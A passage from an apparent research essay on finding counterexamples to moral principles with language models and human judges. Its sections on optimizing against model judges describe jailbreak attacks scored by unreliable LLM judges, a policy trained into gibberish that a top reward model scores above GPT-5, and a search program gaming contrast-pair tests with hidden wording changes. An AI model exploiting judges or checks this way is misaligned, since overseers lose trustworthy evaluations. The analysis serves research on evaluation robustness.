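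Kim and Flanigan's experiment is better evidence that models yield to opinion than for their conclusion that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. The models' first answers matched the benchmark's only 50.3% of the time, about as often as guesses would. If the models' answers had almost no connection to the benchmark's, it isn't surprising that they were equally willing to move towards it or away from it. Models also differ in how much they yield. Misleading claims changed 13.1% of GPT-4o's right answers and 68.2% of GPT-4o-mini's.

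A model can also reach the same verdict as people while interpreting the case differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two human samples on a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models largely reproduced people's ranking of the doctor's character across these four versions.

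People and the models disagreed about why the doctor had spoken up. On a six-point scale, reporting the fraud made almost no difference to one human sample's ratings of how much the doctor wanted to help others (−0.01 points), but it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also rated a doctor who reported the fraud as more hostile towards colleagues, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently.

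Those differences could produce wrong predictions in new cases. Suppose a program writes a version of Push in which the bystander has been quarrelling with the heavy man all morning. People might suspect that the bystander wanted an excuse to push him, and so condemn the act more strongly. A model that tends to assume good motives might fail to predict this, even if it predicted verdicts on the original Push perfectly.

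The doctor story also shows that a high correlation can reveal little about a particular comparison. Across the four versions, one small Llama model's ratings of the doctor's character had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. Yet the model rated the doctor who kept quiet and the one who went to a newspaper almost the same (4.09 and 4.08).

### Optimizing against model judges

AI safety researchers routinely try to raise a judge's score, unlike the researchers in the studies described so far. They try to make a chatbot produce harmful text, and use a second model to judge which attempts succeeded.

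*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a large test of language models as judges of harm. The researchers used five kinds of attack on four chatbot models, kept only the outputs that a first judge flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these harmful, or about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs). On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance.

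The judges may do better than this on ordinary text, because the first judge had already removed the easy cases, such as outright refusals, and left the ones a model had rated harmful. But a search for moral counterexamples would filter its cases in much the same way.

One attack, a version of best-of-*n*, made up to 10,000 attempts at each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Making so many attempts had given the judge many chances to be wrong.

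The researchers also followed several attacks over time. People didn't judge the outputs to be more harmful after further optimization. The judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so this differs from the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw with reward models. The researchers suggest that the attacks mainly stop a chatbot from refusing. After that, more optimization may do little to make its answer more harmful. So the experiment shows that searching can produce many false alarms, but it is weaker evidence that optimization steadily replaces real harm with apparent harm.

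The gibberish experiment by Zhang and colleagues is clearer on that point. They targeted a reward model that had ranked first on a leading benchmark, so it was very good at judging ordinary answers. Before training, only about 1% of the gibberish answers scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same questions, but by the end all 800 did. For example, when asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained model produced repeated fragments of computer code. The reward model gave this output 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

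### Cases that fool only the model, and cases that fool people too

Anyone who reads that answer can see it isn't a story about a dog. A human check would also catch less obvious failures, such as a version of Push that a model rejects because it tends to answer "no".

Other cases would mislead both the model and the people checking it. Suppose a search returns its 100 best cases, of which 60 mislead only the model, 30 mislead people as well, and 10 are genuine counterexamples. If people reject the principle's answer in only the last 40, the check raises the share of genuine counterexamples from 10% to 25%. A second group of people would probably make the same 30 mistakes.

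Improving the stand-in wouldn't help with those 30 cases either. A model that predicted human verdicts perfectly would predict that people reject more often when a case says "kill" instead of "save", and that they condemn Dana more harshly after reading about Amina's cracked lips. Searching against it would be just like searching against people, except that the program could try far more wordings than anyone could afford to test on human judges. A very accurate stand-in might therefore make it easier to find cases that mislead people.

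One could instead use models to find moral reasons that people overlook. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives some grounds for optimism. The study used 100 dilemmas from MoReBench, for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. When three leading models wrote their own lists, they covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas had scored about 70%, so some pessimistic findings may reflect how researchers asked the question.

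However, four much smaller models covered 81.2% to 86.2% of the points, which suggests that listing relevant considerations is fairly easy, or that the automated marking was generous. Deciding how much each consideration matters is harder. If a model's overall judgment differed from people's, we would still need a way to tell which was right.

A model's list of reasons could still help screen cases before they reach human judges. The program could ask the model why the principle's answer is wrong. The case would deserve little attention if the model cited only an irrelevant detail, such as the smell of the heavy man's bread, but a reason such as the bystander's promise would give people something definite to examine. This would screen out only some of the weak cases, because models are also good at producing plausible reasons for a bad verdict.

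### Groups of models, uncertainty and human checks

Using several models would help if they made different mistakes. If *k* models have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

If ten models have unrelated errors, the error variance of their average judgment is a tenth of that for one model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the variance is still 73% of that for one model, and adding more models cannot bring it below 70%.

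Models seem to share many errors. On the scenarios Schröder and colleagues reworded, ratings from OpenAI's models correlated with those from Llama and Centaur at 0.71 to 0.84, more strongly than any of the four models' ratings correlated with people's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that averaging the model judges' scores didn't solve their problems, and that for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. On outputs that every other judge had got wrong, a judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%.

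Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If GPT-4o rejects pushing and o1-mini doesn't, at least one of them is a poor guide to human opinion, and it would be sensible to ask people. The program should also select cases using some models and check them using others, since it may have found a weakness peculiar to the models it searched against. But agreement from the second group wouldn't rule out a weakness that all the models share.

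Relying on a model only when it is confident does little to avoid errors. In the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people disagreed, but its confidence had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the size of its error in predicting people's average rating. GPT-4o-mini made larger errors when it was more confident.

Asking the model the same question more than once may work better. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models whose verdicts changed on repetition were also more likely to change them when the story was rewritten. Repetition can therefore identify unstable verdicts, but not ones that are consistently wrong. Discarding every unstable case could also remove some of the more interesting counterexamples, because instability was most common in morally ambiguous stories.

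Regular human checks are the most dependable safeguard against errors that only the model makes, provided they include the cases the search scores highest. Suppose one case in 10,000 contains a trick that fools the model. A check of 500 random cases would have only a 5% chance of including one, so the model would probably appear accurate. But the search would rank those cases at the top. People therefore need to judge the highest-scoring cases from each round, and the researchers should compare their verdicts with the model's predictions for those cases in particular.

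Checking the top 50 cases in each of 100 rounds, with 20 people per case, would take 100,000 verdicts and cost $25,000, a twentieth of the price of having people judge every case. The researchers could retrain the model on these verdicts and stop the search if its predictions for the top cases kept getting worse. They should also check some cases that the model scored low, because otherwise they would miss counterexamples there that people would find convincing.

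## Contrast pairs that isolate one feature

When people check a machine-found case, they can confirm that they reject the principle's answer without revealing what made them reject it. One way to find out is to write a second version meant to differ in exactly one feature, which makes the two cases a *contrast pair*, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does and nothing else differs, that feature must have made the difference. Unger's Vintage Sedan and Envelope differ in more than one feature, which is why he needed so many variants.

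Pairs can also rule out explanations. Voorhoeve, introducing an interview with Frances Kamm, points out that most people accept diverting the train onto the side track. Diverting it kills one person to save five, just as pushing the man does, so the distinction between killing and letting die can't explain why people judge Switch and Push differently.

### Rachels's two drownings

The standard example of a contrast pair comes from Rachels's *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In 1973 the American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of dying patients. Rachels thought many people accepted this distinction because they believed killing was worse than letting die, and he wrote two cases to test that belief.

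Smith will inherit a lot of money if his six-year-old cousin dies. One evening he sneaks into the bathroom while the boy is in the bath, drowns him, and makes it look like an accident. Jones would also gain from his young cousin's death, and he sneaks in with the same plan. But as he enters, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, and watches him drown.

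The argument runs:

1. The only difference between the cases is that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Jones behaved no better than Smith.
3. If killing were worse in itself than letting die, Jones would have behaved better.
4. So killing is not worse in itself than letting die.

Rachels then applies this conclusion to medicine, arguing that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons. On his account, people tend to think killing is worse because most killings they hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors with good motives. They mistake this difference in motive for a moral difference between killing and letting die.

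The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls this approach "the contrast strategy". Rachels insists that the two cases be "exactly alike" apart from the one difference, because otherwise another difference might explain the verdict. Kamm, who published a paper on the method in 1983, has the same requirement. In the Smith and Jones cases, the motive, the intention and the harm to the victim must all be the same.

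### Hidden differences and features that can't vary alone

Rachels's own pair doesn't quite meet this standard. Smith fakes an accident, which Jones doesn't need to do. Rachels also describes Jones as "delighted" when the boy falls, but doesn't describe Smith's feelings. The fake accident could make Smith look worse, as the delight could for Jones. If these effects cancelled out, readers might see no difference between the men even if they thought killing was worse.

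Readers can also add differences. Someone might suspect that Jones would have lost his nerve, despite reading that he was ready to finish the job. One remedy is to rewrite the cases so that both men are delighted and neither has to fake anything, then ask readers what they assumed. That would remove the known differences, though perhaps not all of them.

Some differences are harder to remove. Smith's cousin would have lived if Smith had stayed at home, while Jones's cousin would have drowned anyway. A person might reasonably think this matters, because Smith takes away a life the boy would have had without him, while Jones only withholds help. We could remove this difference by adding a second murderer who would have drowned Smith's cousin a minute later, but then Smith's case would have a murderer that Jones's case lacks. Thomson discusses similar pairs about husbands who want their wives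 dead, and describes the cases as alike in other respects only "so far as possible".

When a feature can't vary alone, several imperfect pairs are better than one. One pair might also add a second murderer, and another might also change how the boy came to be in danger. If people gave the same verdict on both pairs, neither extra change would be a likely explanation. If the verdicts differed, we would know that something besides the feature affected them.

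Pairs can also give conflicting results. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill says that Rachels's cases suggest killing is no worse than letting die, while Hill's own pairs suggest that it is worse. Hill infers that at least one of these intuitions is mistaken, so each side needs to explain away the intuition that supports the other. Rachels tries to do this with his explanation about motives.

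### The additive fallacy

Another possibility is that both intuitions are right about their own cases, and killing is worse than letting die in some settings but not in others. The objection that Kagan (1988) made famous in *The additive fallacy* rests on this idea. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, explains Kagan's charge as being that arguments like Rachels's covertly depend on the assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. On that assumption, killing would make the same difference wherever it appeared, so a pair of cases that showed no difference in a bathroom would show that there is none in a hospital either.

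But features don't always work like that. Brown discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. With Brown's illustrative numbers:

| | Happy | Unhappy | Effect of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Someone who tested whether happiness makes things better using only cases about virtuous people would conclude that it always does, but with equal numbers of virtuous and vicious people, they would find that it makes no difference on average.

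Brown doesn't think this refutes additivity. The mistake, on his account, is a naive version of it, which says that for any two claims *X* and *Y*

*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(*Y*)

where *v* is the value of the claim's being true. This can't be right in general. If *Y* is the same claim as *X*, the formula makes *v*(*X*) equal to twice itself, so everything has a value of zero. The formula counts whatever *X* and *Y* have in common twice. Brown's corrected version counts it once:

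*v*(*X* and *Y*) = *v*(*X*) + *v*(not-*X* or *Y*)

This is compatible with the Kantian view, and with any other ranking of complete situations. But it doesn't help Rachels, because happiness still adds 2 in one row of the table and subtracts 2 in the other, so we still can't carry a result from one setting to another. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that a thing's goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features. Even if that is right, we would need to know which features to add up. If the relevant feature is deserved happiness, a pair that varies happiness alone tests the wrong feature.

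This objection is less of a problem for a search for counterexamples than for Rachels's argument, which needs the result from the bathroom to hold in the hospital. The save-the-most principle is supposed to hold in every case, so a promise refutes it by making pushing wrong in just one, even if the same promise would make no difference elsewhere.

The objection is stronger when a pair shows no difference. Smith and Jones are both so wicked that many people would give each of them the worst rating on the scale, leaving no room to rate killing as worse. Similarly, a change of wording that has no effect on one case may still affect another.

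### Testing a machine-found case

If a rejection is genuine, we should be able to say which feature of the case makes the principle's answer wrong. We can test this because changing that feature should change the verdict, while changing only the wording or salience should not.

To try this on Push, we need a version in which the share of judges who oppose pushing can clearly rise or fall. In Wiegmann and Meyer's second experiment, a train threatened nine workers, and 44% of participants said that Carl should do nothing instead of pushing the heavy man. Suppose a program adds two familiar details to this case: Carl's promise to keep the man safe, and the long description of how the bread for the man's daughter smells. Suppose also that 75% of judges then say Carl should do nothing, and a critic says the promise shows that the save-the-most principle is false.

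We can write three more versions. One replaces the promise with a remark about the weather of about the same length. Another keeps the promise but cuts the description of the smell. It also keeps the bread and the daughter, because a child's losing her father may well matter morally, and deleting the whole passage would remove her too. The last version makes both changes. These are the shares of judges we would expect to say that Carl should do nothing:

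| Version | Genuine: the promise causes the extra rejections | Spurious: the smell causes them |
|---|---|---|
| As generated | 75% | 75% |
| Promise replaced | 44% | 75% |
| Smell cut | 75% | 44% |
| Both changed | 44% | 44% |

The verdicts of the 44% who reject pushing in every version aren't evidence about the promise, though they may count against the principle for another reason.

Real results would probably be messier. If each change lowered rejection a little, the promise would have swayed some judges and the smell others. Or rejection might fall to 44% whenever either was missing, meaning they worked only in combination. A critic could then say that the description helped judges appreciate what Carl was doing to someone who trusted him. A defender of the principle could reply that the promise mattered only to judges who were already upset. Comparing the four versions would not show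 which of them was right.

Each version should go to new judges, since the original score may have been partly luck. With 100 judges per version, the difference between 75% and 44% would be nearly five times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. At 25 cents a verdict, the 400 verdicts would cost $100. Testing the 50 best cases from a search this way would cost $5,000.

Passing the test would show that the promise caused the extra rejections, but not that those rejections were right. As with physical contact, people could still disagree about whether the promise matters morally.

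### Generating pairs automatically

Writing good variants takes time, so it would help to automate it. Fränken and colleagues started with a diagram of what causes what in a dilemma and had GPT-4 fill in the details. They used the diagram to vary whether the harm was a means to a good result or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. These three two-way choices gave each scenario eight versions, so 50 scenarios produced the 400 items.

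In one scenario, Noor, an architect, can renovate a park. The renovation would improve the park's facilities but temporarily deprive the community of a place it loves. In the avoidable version, the community keeps the park if Noor does nothing, while in the unavoidable version it loses the park anyway because of a city mandate. Fränken and colleagues collected people's judgments on ten scenarios, using only versions in which the harm and the benefit were both mild.

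As expected, people judged an act less permissible when the harm was a means or was avoidable. The researchers reported no clear effect of action versus omission. This is a little puzzling, because their table gives an estimate of 0.08 with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.15, which excludes zero. The estimate is also in the unexpected direction, since people judged harmful actions slightly *more* permissible than omissions.

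This may be another case of hidden differences. To turn the action into an omission, the researchers had a colleague do the renovation and Noor not prevent it. That changes who renovates the park as well as whether Noor acts. They suggest that failing to stop a second agent may produce different intuitions from failing to stop a runaway trolley. They also suspect that readers of the avoidable version assumed someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which would make the harm seem unavoidable.

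GPT-4 also had trouble telling means from side effects when it wrote both versions of a scenario together, so the researchers had it write them separately. That made it easier for the versions to differ in other ways. People rated the harms and benefits about equally in both, but one version could still describe the harm more vividly.

### Preferring omission

A more recent benchmark, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), takes a different approach to action and omission. It presents 218 pairs in which the possible outcomes stay the same but the default is reversed. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and a friend can put it out of its misery. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your instruction, and you must decide whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and you must decide whether to intervene.

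Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer "no" and then "yes". Someone who answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in one version and lets it die in the other, so a preference about the deer doesn't explain the answers. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias.

Comparing the two biases helps separate a preference for omission from sensitivity to wording. If small changes in the text shifted answers at random, double "yes" and double "no" answers should be about equally common. Across eight language models, double "yes" answers averaged 6% and double "no" answers averaged 30%. The rate of double "no" answers ranged from 55% for Gemma 3 12B to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave two "yes" answers 23% of the time.

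These figures overstate how common the problem is in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues kept scenarios in which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers, because they expected more omission bias in these. In the scenarios they left out, the average was about 12%. They also tested only models, so we can't tell from the results how people would answer.

A more serious difficulty is that "no" always means doing nothing in these questions. Cheung and colleagues found that models tend to answer "no" regardless of wording, which would make a model appear to prefer omission. One could separate the two by also asking a question where "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you leave your friend to decide?" A judge who prefers omission would answer "yes" to that, while one who just tends to answer "no" would still do so.

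A preference for omission also isn't necessarily a mistake. If Rachels is wrong and causing a death is worse than allowing one, someone could have a good reason to say "no" in both versions. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either action or inaction is morally better.

The same reversal would be useful for Push. In a mirror version, another bystander is about to push the heavy man, and Carl can prevent it. Under the save-the-most principle, Carl should now do nothing. Judges who say Carl should not push the man himself and should stop the other bystander object to the killing itself. Judges who say Carl should neither push nor intervene may only object to his getting involved, and they agree with the principle in the mirror version.

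Asking a judge to imagine the mirror version of a case is no substitute for presenting it. When Lee and colleagues told models to imagine the mirror version before answering, the average rate at which they answered "no" to both versions rose from 30% to 57%. Asking them to think step by step reduced that rate to 14%, but the rate at which they answered "yes" to both rose from 6% to 14%.

### Asking whether a feature matters

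One could also ask people directly whether they care about a promise, instead of inferring it from a contrast pair. The philosopher Philip Stratton-Lake suggested that answers to such questions might be more stable than overall verdicts. People disagree about whether to push the heavy man, but it is hard to imagine anyone denying that his death counts against pushing him.

In a series of experiments reported in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017), participants read trolley cases and said how far they agreed that the death of one innocent person "counts against" the act and that saving five "counts in favour" of it. Most framing effects were small, and replacing "Abigail" with "you" made no detectable difference.

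Fewer participants agreed with the statements than Stratton-Lake had expected. Depending on the experiment and the statement, between about 6% and 40% disagreed. About 77% agreed that saving five people counted in favour of diverting the train (Switch), but only about 62% agreed that it counted in favour of pushing the man (Push). When the same people judged both cases, 20% gave inconsistent answers about whether saving five counted in favour, and 17% about whether the one death counted against. Five lives are worth the same in both cases, so some participants may have been reporting their overall verdict on the action.

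Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that and reran two of the experiments with the original questions and with clearer ones. Participants given the clearer questions began by saying what the agent should do, so that they wouldn't use the later questions to express that judgment. They could then only agree or disagree with the statement that the death was "a negative aspect" of the act and, considered on its own, counted against it.

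In the first experiment, agreement was 70% with the original questions and 90% with the clearer ones, and inconsistent answers fell from 23% to 10%. The second experiment tested whether the order of the cases affected answers. With the original questions, 91% agreed that saving five counted in favour of acting in Switch when they saw it first, but only 62% agreed when they saw it after Push. With the clearer questions, the figures were 95% and 93%.

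Dabbagh's result is good evidence that careful questions help. But Dabbagh changed the instructions, the questions and the answer format all at once, so the comparison isn't a contrast pair, and we can't tell which change helped. Dabbagh also concedes that participants might have agreed only that the death was a negative aspect, not that it counted against acting. The statement asserted both, so it may have led some participants to the expected answer.

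For a machine-found case, it would be useful to supplement the pair test by asking judges directly whether the promise counts against pushing. If they say it does, and they reject pushing only when the promise is present, both results suggest that the promise made the difference. But a defender of the save-the-most principle can agree that a promise counts for something and still think that nine lives count for more. So a yes to the direct question is much weaker evidence against the principle than a changed verdict.

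### How a search could exploit pairs

Suppose a team rewards its program for finding cases that pass the pair test. The program now has a reason to produce pairs that look clean and aren't. When it removes Carl's promise, it could also change "kill" to "save" a few sentences later, or give the heavy man a sneer. Rejection would fall, and the promise would get the credit. The measured effect of removing the promise would be

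effect of the promise + effect of the hidden difference + luck

and a program that kept the pairs with the largest effects would tend to select for all of these.

The program can game the wording half of the test too. If it chooses its own rewordings, it can change "bridge" to "footbridge", leave the description of the bread alone, and find that the verdict is stable. It could also choose cases that nearly every judge already rejects, where a harmful wording would have little visible effect.

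The generator therefore shouldn't write the variants that test its own cases. Someone else could replace one sentence and leave every other word unchanged, which a computer can easily check. People who don't know which feature is being tested could then read both versions and list every difference they notice, including differences in what they assumed about the characters. A computer comparison would catch the sneer, but it wouldn't show that some readers took Carl and the heavy man for strangers in the version without the promise.

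## Designing panels of human judges that resist manipulation

A contrast pair can show that judges rejected pushing because of Carl's promise, but the same judges might have answered differently if they had read another case first. So anyone running a search has to decide who should judge and how to present the cases. Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates, since their work involves thinking about cases like Push.

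### Are philosophers better judges?

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order changed all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts and seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted.

The doctrine of double effect says that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62% of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine afterwards, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases shifted opinion in the same direction, the gap grew to 70% against 28%.

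Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for philosophers who could resist such effects. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, 32% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 79% when they were described as deaths. The figures for the others were 43% and 83%.

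Philosophers who specialized in ethics, knew the cases, or called themselves experts on them were no less affected by the order of the cases. Among the ethics specialists, 26% rated Switch and the case paired with it as equally bad when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. That shift was larger than the one among other philosophers, though the difference could be chance. The earlier finding that order affects which principles philosophers endorse didn't replicate. This time 59% endorsed double effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, so we know much more about how order affects philosophers' verdicts on cases than about how it affects their principles.

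Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and lay people on five biases: the "save" and "kill" wordings, the change of perspective, the disease-problem wording, decoy options, and mental accounting, in which people treat equal gains or losses differently depending on how they group them. With the five cases combined, the changes affected both groups' judgments. The effect was slightly smaller for ethicists, but that difference could have been due to chance.

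When the biases were considered separately, only the disease-problem wording had a significant effect on the ethicists, while both that wording and the "save" and "kill" wording had significant effects on lay people. This is weak evidence that ethicists can resist some crude changes of wording. But Horvath and Wiegmann told a reader that the "save" and "kill" result wouldn't survive a correction for testing several biases at once.

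Unger's added options had already swayed lay people, and Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer's *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that ethicists were no less susceptible. In fact, Horvath's *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (2022) says that the order in which people saw the two-option and six-option versions made a highly significant difference to the ethicists' verdicts but not to the lay people's.

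Horvath compares this with chess, where an average club player beats an international master in about 0.6% of games. Masters get that good by judging thousands of positions and quickly finding out whether they were right. Philosophers get no such feedback on their verdicts, even when an irrelevant detail has swayed them. Without known correct answers to moral cases, it is hard to see how anyone could train to judge them expertly.

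Philosophers may also share mistakes because they learned from the same examples. In Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body didn't stop it. Philosophers widely accept diverting the trolley here. Mike Otsuka, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suggested this may be because they first met Loop alongside Switch. When Otsuka instead showed students a looping case after a case like Push, most of those who voted said diverting the trolley was wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the papers' conclusions. But if Otsuka is right, asking more philosophers would repeat the error.

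There is little evidence that philosophers' verdicts deserve extra weight. A panel could still use philosophers to work out what a principle implies and to examine the reasons judges give.

### One careful judge or a survey?

Frances Kamm wouldn't use a panel. In a passage from *Intricate Ethics* quoted in Norcross's *Off Her Trolley* (2008), she advises readers to consider their own verdicts on as many cases as they need, then look for a principle that accounts for them all. She thinks one person who analyses the grounds for their verdicts will accomplish more than "mere surveys" can.

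Norcross replies that nobody else seems to share some of the verdicts Kamm relies on, although he has tried them on students, colleagues, friends and family. Surveys can also reveal problems that no single judge would notice. In several classes, Norcross sent half the students out of the room and gave the rest Unger's case with four options. Each time, 75% to 85% said it was at least permissible to send the heavy skater in front of the trolley. They all said that removing the two middle options would make no moral difference.

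The other students then came back and judged the case without those options. In all but one class, between 65% and 75% said it was permissible only to do nothing. They also agreed that the extra options wouldn't matter. So most students in each half were sure the options made no difference, yet the halves usually reached opposite verdicts. No student could have discovered this alone, because each had judged only one version.

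These were informal votes, and Norcross shares Unger's view of the skater. Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because the students themselves said the options were irrelevant. That makes this a better test than one where the researcher decides what is relevant.

Kamm is right that the percentage of people who think pushing someone is wrong doesn't explain why it is wrong. But a program that only had to persuade Kamm could learn her blind spots. It seems better to collect verdicts from many people and have a few of them work carefully through the reasons.

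### Why more judges don't solve the problem

Suppose the principle's answer is right, but each of 25 judges has a probability *e* of wrongly rejecting it. If they err independently, the chance that a majority rejects it is

Σ C(25, *k*) · *e<sup>k</sup>* · (1 − *e*)<sup>25 − *k*</sup>, summed from *k* = 13 to 25

where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from 25. When *e* is 35%, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. This is the idea behind the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Now suppose the program finds a frame that raises each judge's error rate to 65%. The majority is then wrong about 94% of the time.

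| Judges | Majority wrong if each errs 35% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 25 | 6% | 94% |
| 101 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A larger panel makes the majority more reliable in the first column and less reliable in the second, and you can't tell from the votes which column applies. Shifts this large do happen. If we drew panels of 25 from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers, a majority would choose the gamble in about 3% of panels given the "saved" wording and in over 99.9% given the "die" wording.

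### Different wordings, and no case beforehand

One defence is to give different judges different wordings. Suppose five of the 25 judges read the program's version and err 65% of the time, while the rest read versions by other writers and err 35% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 17% of the time, compared with 94% if all 25 read the program's version. Leaving out the program's version would reduce this to 6%, but a few judges should read it so that the team can measure its effect.

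Twenty-five judges are too few for that measurement, though. The team would need about 100 per version, as in the pair test. And if all the writers describe the heavy man's fall in the same gruesome way, comparing their versions won't show how the gruesome detail affects the judges.

Giving each judge both wordings is less useful. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, people who had just seen a similar problem with the opposite wording split more evenly on the second problem. That reduces the gap between the wordings, but an even split isn't necessarily nearer the truth, and the first problem has influenced the answer to the second.

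Judges should also see the case under test before any others. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel's *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes verdicts only on acts people normally accept, and only when a case involving an unacceptable act comes immediately before. The first condition seems too strict, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found a small order effect on Push. But the effect on Switch was over three times as large, which fits the general pattern.

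### Separate or joint presentation

Judges can also see two cases side by side, which makes the cases easier to compare but may change what judges think of each. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) reports an experiment with two emergencies. In one, you can divert a runaway boxcar from three workers towards one. In the other, you can open a trapdoor and drop a large man in front of a boxcar to save five people.

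Of the participants shown only the first emergency, 75.5% said they would divert the boxcar. Of those shown only the second, 41% said they would drop the man. A third group faced both at once and had time to use only one switch. In this group, 45% chose to drop the man, 18.1% chose to divert the boxcar, and the rest chose to do nothing.

The fall from 75.5% to 18.1% doesn't necessarily show inconsistency, because someone who approves of both acts has a good reason to choose the one that saves five people instead of three. A later experiment, in which participants rated how moral each act was, did find a small reversal. People who judged the acts separately gave diverting 6.0 out of 10 and dropping 5.0, but people who compared them directly rated dropping as slightly more moral. *Moral preference reversals* found that the type of question can also reverse a ranking. A direct killing that saved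 many people ranked first more often when participants did a matching task (typically, supplying a number that would make two options equal) than when they chose between the acts or rated them.

Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people who see both cases look for a principle they can easily put into words. "Save as many as possible" and "never harm anyone" are easier to state than the doctrine of double effect, which would allow diverting the boxcar but not dropping the man. In one version of their second experiment, the share who did nothing rose from 12.5% when people saw only the diversion to 34.5% when they saw both emergencies.

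Presenting cases together can lead judges to give consistent verdicts that they wouldn't otherwise endorse. Someone who accepts diverting and rejects dropping may be right about both but unable to explain the difference. This is a particular risk when testing the save-the-most principle, which is very easy to state. Judges should therefore judge each case separately first, and a later joint verdict shouldn't replace those separate verdicts.

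### Time to think and a second verdict

Giving judges more time to reflect may not make them less susceptible to order and framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49. They were less likely to rate the two trolley cases as equally bad, but the order and framing effects were no smaller.

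Thinking about a case for a day might help more than thinking for fifteen seconds, but someone who has only read the "kill" version may spend that day finding reasons for the verdict it produced. Reconsidering a case seems more useful when people have something new to compare it with. In *Fallible but improvable*, for example, participants corrected some of their inconsistent answers after seeing both cases on one screen.

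Asking judges again after a week can at least reveal which verdicts are unstable. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of verdicts crossed the midpoint of the scale over about a week. Dismissing unreliable judges wouldn't be practical. Only 46% of participants had no such reversals across six dilemmas, and most of the others had just one, so a strict rule would remove more than half the panel. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would reverse.

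Asking judges the same question twice also won't reveal an error that the wording causes both times, so half the judges should reread their original version and half should read a reworded one. If 14% of the first group and 25% of the second change their verdicts, ordinary wavering probably explains 14 points of the second group's 25%, and the new wording explains the other 11. The team should recruit more judges than it needs, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong started with 461 participants and had usable data from 288 after the second round.

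### Hiding the principle and hearing an opponent

Judges shouldn't know which principle is under test until they have given their verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research showing that people sometimes abandon a verdict when they realize it conflicts with a general principle they accept. That can be good reasoning, but here it would let the principle influence the verdict that is supposed to test it. A judge who dislikes utilitarianism might also reject an answer just because it sounds utilitarian.

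The principle being tested is easier to hide from lay people than from philosophers. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's sample, 77% of philosophers were familiar with both the trolley problem and double effect, compared with 9% of non-philosophers. A philosopher who reads about a heavy man on a bridge will probably guess what the case is meant to test.

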